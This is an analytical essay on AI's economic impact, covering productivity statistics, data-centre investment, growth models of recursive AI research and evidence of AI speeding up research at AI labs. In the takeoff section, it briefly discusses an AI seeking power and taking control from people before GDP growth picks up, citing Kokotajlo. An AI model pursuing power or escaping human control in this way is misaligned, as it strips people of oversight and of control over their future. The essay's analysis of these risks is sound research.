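American productivity has grown faster in this decade than in the last. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour is now about 5.4% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at 1.5% a year.

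Figures for single quarters are less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, then raised the estimate to 4.9%. The revision also raised estimated growth over the past year to 2.4%, from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but the timing of the pickup supports their conclusion, since few firms used generative AI before 2023. The size of the pickup also supports it. Even if the 2.2% of hours that workers say they save had raised output per hour by a full 2.2%, AI would explain only about two fifths of the 5.4% pickup. Carollo and colleagues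 still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity and that most of the transition is ahead.

Other economists attribute the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 at least partly to AI, as Baslandze and colleagues note. The best known is Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, one of the economists who developed the J-curve. He also expects much more to come, and speaks of "the potential to have massive productivity gains" in Wells's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026).

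Industry figures support this view better than the national total. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) suggests this may be an early effect of AI.

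But the sector has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about six points of the 13.7% are unusual. As the sector produces roughly 5% of GDP, those six points would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth. Some of that may come from selling AI rather than using it, because a data centre full of new servers produces a lot with very few staff, even if none of them use AI.

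A wider comparison suggests a smaller role for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were behind the national pickup, the gap in growth between the most exposed group and the others should have widened.

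### What executives report

Most executives say AI has not affected productivity at their own firms, where they could notice effects too small to find in national statistics. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

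They expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% in total, or 2.25% among the Americans. The American figure is about 0.75% a year, which would be a noticeable improvement on recent growth but nowhere near a transformation.

The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues were more positive. Asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate the change in revenue per worker. By this measure, the gain in 2025 was only about 0.6%.

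Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects better quality and revenue that has yet to arrive. Executives could also be overestimating what AI does for them. Even the lower figure may be too high for the country as a whole, because the gains were most closely associated with improving products and reaching customers. If AI helps one hotel win guests from another, revenue per worker rises at the first hotel and falls at the second, and national output may not change.

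Companies also have reasons to sound enthusiastic about AI in public. They increasingly mention it when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but investors like to hear that spending on AI is paying off.

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, over 20% expected to use it within six months, and just over 21% did, according to TechInformed's summary of a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2023 they had expected adoption to grow about twice as fast as it did. Predicting how much a tool will add to output is much harder than predicting whether the firm will use it, so this record only mildly supports the executives' productivity forecasts.

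### The data-centre boom

AI also raises GDP before anyone uses it, because GDP includes investment. A new data centre counts toward GDP at its cost, even if its owner never finds enough customers.

Investment in data centres raises GDP growth substantially only while it is rising as a share of GDP, and imports reduce the amount it adds. Suppose this investment rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in one year, and half of the extra spending goes on imported servers and chips. It then adds half a percentage point to GDP growth that year. If it stays at 2% of GDP the next year, it adds almost nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1%, it subtracts half a point.

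Soto and colleagues estimated AI investment's real contribution to GDP growth by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade. These items added meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the net amount varied a lot because computer imports surged in some quarters. The estimate also includes ordinary software and office computers because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

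Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, these increases have pushed up overall inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that data-centre investment is putting upward pressure on interest rates, but weaker housing investment is offsetting it for now. Total investment has therefore risen by less than spending on data centres.

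Most firms that use AI rent this equipment through subscriptions and own little of it. Only about 15% of the productivity gains that Baslandze and colleagues calculated came from firms adding capital of their own. The construction boom and the gains from using AI therefore occur mostly in different companies, which makes the two effects easier to tell apart.

### What GDP misses

GDP leaves out unpaid work at home and free services such as chatbots. If AI saves a parent an hour of planning meals or helping with homework, the family gains an hour but GDP stays the same.

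Economic statistics can also miss improvements in the quality of work. The International Center for Law & Economics describes a study by Choi and Xie in which accountants who used AI closed their clients' monthly books 7.5 days sooner and recorded 12% more detail. If the clients pay the same fee as before, statisticians will probably record the same output. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that the national accounts may understate AI's contribution for reasons like this.

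Falling prices are harder to deal with. Statisticians measure the output of many services by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose a translation agency starts using AI, halves its prices and translates twice as many documents. Its revenue is unchanged. Measured output correctly doubles if the index records the price cut, but if the index misses it, output and productivity both appear flat.

These gaps could hide a benefit that matters to people, but they are probably too small to hide an economic transformation. If 150 million Americans would each pay $500 a year for AI they now get free, the missing value would be $75 billion, or about 0.25% of GDP. This missing value would lower measured growth only while it was increasing, as with the hidden investment behind the J-curve.

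### A small effect or the start of a large one

The data so far fit two very different futures, which the table below illustrates with invented figures. AI eventually raises output by 3% in one and by 30% in the other. Both paths follow the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies.

| Year | Output gain if the final effect is 3% | Output gain if the final effect is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
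| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2027 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 2028 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 2030 | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| 2035 | 3.0% | 28.4% |

The two paths are almost identical up to 2026. In 2027 they differ by only about 0.2% of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest revision changed a single quarter's level of productivity by more than that, roughly 0.3%. The paths separate quickly after 2027, but someone looking only at national output could not tell which one the economy was on until about 2028.

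Time saved per user could be an earlier indicator of AI's economic effect. In a survey at the end of 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and the time saved came to 2.0% of all workers' hours. The average user saved about 5% of their hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. If every worker saved that much with AI, the total would be only about 5%. A large effect requires each user to save much more, or agents to do work that no employee handles. Gains from such agents would not appear in the survey, because it covers only workers' own use of AI.

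Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. The test would be cleaner if it excluded companies that sell AI or rent out computing power, since their output can rise sharply while their customers gain little. If productivity still grew faster at the remaining exposed firms, such as banks and consultancies, that would be good evidence that using AI makes firms more productive.

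If spending on data centres levels off and productivity keeps growing quickly, the gains must be coming from something other than construction. If productivity growth slows at the same time, the investment boom probably contributed to the earlier growth. Another check is the forecast by the executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed, who expected a gain of about 1.8% in 2026, calculated by the same method that gave 0.6% for 2025. If the next survey again finds that firms perceive much larger gains than their revenue and employment imply, delayed revenue will be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

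The employment data are mixed. In the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees in the past six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found essentially no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 16% relative to trend since ChatGPT's release, while employment of senior staff held steady. If AI is beginning to replace workers on a large scale, the decline should spread to experienced staff while their employers' output holds up. If output falls too, weak demand is a more likely cause than AI.

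## How human-level AI could speed up growth itself

Growth can stay high after AI has spread through the economy only if each gain produces further gains. Economists have studied two feedback loops that could sustain growth this way. Machines could take over labour and build more machines, and AI could take over the research that improves technology, including AI itself.

### Machines that build more machines

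A country can't keep growing quickly today just by adding machines, because the number of people who work with them barely grows. A bakery with two bakers and ten ovens gains little from an eleventh oven. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that lasting growth in rich countries has instead come from technology, which has made each worker about 2% more productive each year since the industrial revolution.

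If machines did all the work, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Growth would then depend on capital alone:

g = s × A − d

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is annual output per dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. US capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so A is 1 / 3.5 = 0.29. With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, growth would be 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2% a year.

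That is no faster than today, so replacing every worker with a machine would not speed up growth if the machines cost as much, relative to what they produce, as today's capital. For a robot, A is the value of a year's work divided by the robot's price, so one that costs $100,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year has an A of 0.5. If the machines did work worth their full price every year, A would be 1 and growth would be 20%.

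| Yearly output per $1 of capital | Depreciation | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| $0.50 | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| $1 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| $1 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| $2 | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The saving rate would probably change too, but the direction is hard to predict. Higher returns could lead people to save more, or to save less because they would need to set aside less to reach the same wealth. Income would also move from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income.

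Growth is fast but steady when A is constant, and it accelerates if technology keeps raising A, because each generation of machines builds the next one faster.

The loop could begin before machines can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines unaided, while people still help to produce what consumers buy. If capital earns a third of the income in consumer industries and the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by about 6.7% a year. This assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of exactly one in those industries. If the elasticity is higher, consumption eventually grows almost as fast as the stock of machines, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. If the elasticity is lower, human labour limits growth, and consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive.

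### Robots, chips and energy

AI that matches people only at cognitive work would not complete this loop. Machines would also have to mine copper, pour concrete, lay cables and repair each other. They would have to cost much less than the value of what they produce in a few years.

Chips make the condition harder to meet because they become obsolete quickly. If machines lasted about five years on average, depreciation would be near 20%, and growth would be only 5% even if machines produced output equal to their own value every year. Construction time also lowers growth. If two years passed between paying for a machine and using it, the 20% growth rate in the table would fall to about 14%.

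Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will soon impose a hard limit on growth. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 20% a year, it would match all that sunlight in about 47 years. That would allow decades of very fast growth, provided that builders could double the energy supply every four years.

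Scarce resources could still slow growth before they ran out. Trammell and Korinek model this by giving resources a fixed share of income. Long-run growth then equals TFP growth divided by the income share of inputs people can't build more of. Today those inputs are labour and natural resources, which together earn about two thirds of income, so TFP growth of 1% a year supports 1.5% growth. After full automation, natural resources would be the only such input, with 5% of income, and the same TFP growth would support 20% growth.

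An economy could take more than a century to approach that rate. If it started from today's output per dollar of capital, with the same saving and depreciation as before, its growth would reach only about 8% after 70 years. A quick transformation therefore requires AI to make machines much cheaper relative to what they produce, or to speed up technical progress.

### How ideas get harder to find

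Technical progress usually has diminishing returns, because researchers find the easier improvements first. A simple model describes this as

growth of technology = R / T^β

where R is research input, T is the level of technology, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the American economy.

If research input suddenly rises tenfold, technology at first improves ten times as fast. But each improvement makes the next one harder, so progress eventually slows to its old rate, with technology about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (10^(1/3.1) = 2.1). Adding a fixed number of AI researchers would therefore speed up growth only temporarily.

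For progress to accelerate, better technology has to raise research input enough to more than offset the extra difficulty of research. When technology doubles, research input has to rise more than 2^β-fold, or more than 8.6-fold if β is 3.1. A richer economy can afford more research, but probably not that much more. With human workers, doubling TFP raises output about 2.8-fold in the long run, once firms have added the capital that the better technology justifies. If research spending rises in proportion to output, it also rises only about 2.8-fold, far less than 8.6-fold.

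### Why software could accelerate on its own

Once AI does all software research, each doubling of AI software's efficiency also doubles research input, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates, even with a fixed number of chips, as long as β is below one.

| β | Research needed to keep up the pace after each doubling | AI researchers after each doubling | Time for the next doubling |
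|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 21% shorter |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 2 times | 15% longer |
| 3.1 | 8.6 times | 2 times | 4.3 times as long |

In the first row, if one doubling takes a year, infinitely many would fit into less than five years, which can't happen in reality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that obstacles usually slow this kind of growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. For automated AI research, nobody knows where the slowdown would begin.

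Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* estimates which row of the table applies by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which implies a β below one. Forethought concludes that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips.

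This comparison may overstate how productive software research is, because researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. If much of the progress came from those experiments, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says economists still need to measure how productive research is when it isn't growing at its usual steady rate, and whether the economy meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration once growth helps pay for research.

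Software research may not need to meet the condition alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up the others. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. If β for software is 1.2, progress from software alone slows down. But if each doubling of software efficiency also leads to chips that are 23% faster, research input rises 2.46-fold. That is more than the 2.3-fold increase needed to maintain the pace, so progress accelerates.

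Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors make output infinite within six years. Bottleneck tasks don't change this result, as long as automation spreads to them fast enough.

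The six years are best read as a sign of how strong the loops could become under these assumptions. An economy can't produce infinite output, so some assumption would have to fail before then, and the simulation doesn't show which one or when. It also assumes that software research is already fully automated, which AI companies have not achieved.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the route from AI investment to economic growth and back again. Anyone can run the model online and change its assumptions. It goes through the same cycle repeatedly:

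1. The economy invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software.
2. The model converts this investment into effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.
3. Some effective compute goes into training, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs the trained models and determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.
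4. AI, people and other capital produce output. Users choose whether people who lose their tasks all move to the remaining ones or all stop working.
5. A single planner divides the output between consumption and investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

The model calculates how output, consumption, investment and the share of automated tasks change over time. It also calculates how the planner divides compute between training AI models and running them.

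The timing depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation requires. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips improve about 1.5-fold, investment in them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient (11.25-fold before rounding). Growing tenfold a year, effective compute would reach the required level in four years if full automation needs 10,000 times today's amount, and in ten years if it needs ten billion times as much.

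Users can also change how well AI work substitutes for human work, how productive research is, how costly it is to expand quickly, and how efficient chips can ultimately become. These settings determine how strongly early automation feeds back into growth.

GATE's treatment of tasks is probably its most serious weakness for predicting how long human-level AI would take to transform the economy. The model automates tasks as effective compute grows and doesn't treat manual tasks separately, so enough compute automates both a plumber's work and a translator's. In reality, robots that can do manual work may arrive long after AI can do nearly all office work.

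The planner may also make better investment decisions than real investors would. In the basic version, it knows how AI will develop and takes into account the benefits to everyone. Real investors face more uncertainty, and competitors may capture much of the benefit of their research. Optional settings add uncertainty and weaken incentives to do research, and both changes tend to reduce investment.

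Epoch AI also notes that GATE does not account for possible shortages of good training data, or for new kinds of task that might appear as AI takes over old ones. The model also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which lowers its growth rates. GATE is therefore better for finding out which assumptions produce fast growth than for predicting when it will happen.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

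The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from an eleven-week study METR carried out at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

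The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

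METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, this means it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers feel sure the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. They think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when it began.

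Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

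Including unreleased internal models makes it much less plausible that capabilities jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue for that explanation from the public models alone.

Capabilities can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of models that reason before they answer. The effect of this new method on the rate of progress could fade. But developers introduced reasoning models well before October 2025, so METR's baseline already includes part of their effect, and they are unlikely to explain all of the later acceleration.

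In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But its findings led it to think those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

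By late November, Google DeepMind's message had changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than an internal index, but the October report may already be out of date.

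Even if progress at Google DeepMind has been steady, AI may have contributed to it. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research input to keep improving at the same rate, and AI could have supplied some of that input. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may also differ in how well they use AI. On the public evidence, some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but it is uncertain whether AI has doubled the rate of progress there, and there is less reason to think AI has doubled it across the industry.

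### Compute, experiments and the limits of extra researchers

Even a doubling of AI progress would be much smaller than the speed-up some researchers report in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working:

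1. Better models come from more training compute and better algorithms. If growth in compute doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's result is uncertain.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
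3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast to maintain it.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. These reports only weakly support the estimate, because developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on how well extra research work can make up for scarce experiments. The next table assumes that research work and experiments matter equally at first, and that only the amount of research work increases.

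| Amount of research work | Speed of progress if elasticity is 1 | Speed of progress if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast with the same experiments. METR's central estimate is therefore some evidence that compute is not yet such a tight limit. Researchers might, for example, use AI to choose more informative experiments or catch programming mistakes before an expensive run. But METR's lower estimates would fit an elasticity of 0.5 quite well, and the limit could tighten as research work grows relative to compute.

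Some work also has to happen in sequence. A researcher may need the result of one experiment before designing the next, and adding colleagues won't make the first experiment finish sooner. If a tenth of a project has to happen one step at a time, unlimited extra researchers could make the project at most ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models ignore this limit, because they assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but possibly a later one. The limit would be weaker if AI researchers thought faster, rather than just being more numerous.

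More chips would allow more experiments, but investment in chips can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long without a faster-growing economy. If that investment started at 1% of output and the economy barely grew, it would take up 39% of output after four years and nearly all of it after five. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as chips improved and the economy expanded. A software loop that works without many more chips could avoid this limit for a while.

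### From faster research to faster growth

A research breakthrough raises national output only after people or machines use it to produce something. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not transform it. So even if a laboratory developed AI far beyond human level, the economy might still grow slowly because there were too few robots to do the physical work.

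Faster research could shorten that delay by making robots cheaper and more capable. If machines could do all the work and each year produced output worth half their own value, the economy would grow by 7.5% a year with a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%. If research then raised their output per dollar by 20% a year, growth would reach about 21% after four years. But if robots produced no more per dollar than today's capital does, building more of them would increase output by only about 2% a year, however good the AI that controlled them.

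## How long the interval would be: the competing answers

Estimates of the interval run from less than zero to several decades. They differ mainly over whether today's causes of delay, such as slow adoption, scarce robots and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, would persist once AI matched people at cognitive work. Another dispute is whether there would be any warning from growth before AI became extremely powerful.

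### Growth before the strongest AI

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects weaker AI systems to radically transform the world before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence. Takeoff means the change from AI with little influence to AI with overwhelming influence. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom instead used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

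Christiano argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build very powerful AI. If the strongest systems could double output in a year, slightly weaker ones might raise it by 50% a year, probably years earlier. Companies would want to sell the weaker systems, and software can reach customers within months. The argument assumes that imperfect agents can do valuable jobs, that firms adopt them quickly, and that bottleneck tasks don't cancel most of the gain. If these assumptions hold, the interval would be negative, meaning the economy would speed up before AI matched people at everything.

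*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a table for an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people. AI output triples every year, while human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | about 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

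Output almost doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and a little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling. Takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, even though growth looks fairly ordinary until about three years before output doubles in a year. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would grow by 1% in one year, 11% in the next and 100% in the third, and takeoff would be fast. Christiano's prediction depends on how quickly AI output grows once it is large enough to affect total growth.

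### Capability before growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his debate with Christiano and reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker AI will come before stronger AI but denies that the weaker AI has to matter much economically. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did so in 1942, but no earlier version had produced useful power. If AI has a similar threshold, such as the ability to improve itself without help, systems just below it might add little to economic output, and those just above it could become far more capable before firms had time to use them.

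Christiano's test is also demanding. It requires world output to double within a year at some point, after weaker AI has been in wide use for several years. The test would not be met if AI went from economically useful to superintelligent in two years, or if it took control from people before that doubling.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that people could lose control over the future before GDP growth accelerates. For AI to raise GDP, firms have to deploy it widely, and customers have to buy what it helps produce. An AI seeking power might only need to defeat or outmanoeuvre its opponents. His historical example is European colonisation. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and this one shows only that power can shift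 before growth accelerates.

This position depends on rapid progress in capability but is compatible with long delays before firms adopt AI and national output rises. The slower AI spreads through the economy, the less useful GDP is as a warning. Someone who agrees with "AI as Normal Technology" about how slowly firms adopt AI could still agree with Kokotajlo about what the statistics would not show.

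Events up to late 2026 fit Kokotajlo's view better than a strong version of Christiano's. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics while American productivity has grown at close to its long-run average. But Christiano's prediction is about the last few years before output doubles within a single year, and nobody knows whether those years have begun.

### A short wait for a remote employee

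Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* gives one reason why growth could stay ordinary and then jump. Firms have to do a lot of work before they can use today's models well. Aschenbrenner expects later models to behave like a remote employee who joins calls, reads documents and takes on a project, so firms could use them with much less redesign. Many firms might not finish adapting to the weaker models before the later ones arrived, and some might choose to wait, so much of AI's value would appear at once.

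Growth would depend heavily on how quickly firms adopted AI. Free cognitive work would raise output by 50% if the elasticity between tasks were 0.5 and displaced workers did nothing else. That would add about 14% a year to growth if firms made the whole change in three years, or about 4% a year if they took ten. Either way, the extra growth would end unless machines also took over physical work or AI sped up research. Aschenbrenner expects both, with automated AI researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and then helping to develop robots. Moll and Imas cite the resulting forecast that the economy will grow by 30% a year or more in the decade ahead.

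The remote-employee argument holds for AI that has all of an employee's abilities, including learning on the job. Current agents can't learn on the job, which matters less for freelance projects than for permanent jobs. A firm with an agent that could do 90% of an office job would still need the redesign that Aschenbrenner expects it to avoid.

Amodei expects somewhat slower growth. Moll and Imas cite his forecast as 10 to 15% a year, and Princeton (2026) cites it as 10 to 20%. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" but says that experiments would still take time and that laws and habits would still change slowly. Double-digit growth would therefore require AI to avoid many delays, but not all of them.

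### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the 2026 model of automated AI research, built a more explicit model for Open Philanthropy in 2023. It measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that a firm would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if it prioritized them.

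The central version of the model assumes that automating 100% of cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, going from 20% to 100% would take four years. It takes less time in the model because investors spend more as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software.

Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year. These were personal judgements informed by the model.

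Davidson's estimate of the years a takeoff would last measures what AI could do, not how quickly firms would use it. If firms automated work as soon as it was profitable, they would have automated a great deal by the time AI reached human level, and the interval would be close to zero or negative. But a firm that could reorganise within a year may take five. Davidson's definition also covers only cognitive tasks, so an economy could reach the end of the takeoff with people still doing nearly all its plumbing, nursing and construction.

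### Broad automation instead of research

In their 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. They later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

Their main argument is that AI would have a far larger effect by doing most jobs than by improving research and development. Official estimates credit private research and development with only about 0.2 percentage points a year of American productivity growth, so making that contribution five times as large would add 0.8 points. Labour earns more than half of national income, and AI that could do most jobs would add to growth through machines that build more machines as well as through better technology.

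They also doubt that AI can fully automate research much earlier than other work. Researchers run equipment, manage projects, persuade colleagues and notice when something looks odd. An AI that could do all this could probably do most other jobs too. On this view, there would be no long period of rapid progress in laboratories with little change in the wider economy. Growth would start to rise before AI reached human level, as AI spread through ordinary work, and would require enormous investment in computing and equipment.

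The 0.2-point figure probably understates the value of research, because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Progress since 2025 also counts somewhat against Erdil and Barnett. AI has become extremely good at mathematics and programming, and METR found that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. But people there still direct the work, so this evidence does not show that AI can do a researcher's whole job.

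Broad automation could still be decades away. Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil helped build, predicts 30% annual growth by 2035 with its standard settings. But Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes Erdil as saying he personally does not expect growth in the United States to average 30% over the next ten years.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They agree that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, but argue that such models depend on five assumptions that are unlikely to all hold at once.

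**Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.** A million extra workers could move between offices, warehouses and hospital wards, but each kind of AI or robot has to be good enough for its own job. The best reply is that AI is already spreading faster than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. If that share grew by 27% a year, it would reach 60% in ten years. But a task that AI assists with still needs a person, so this trend is weak evidence about full automation, and weaker still about physical work.

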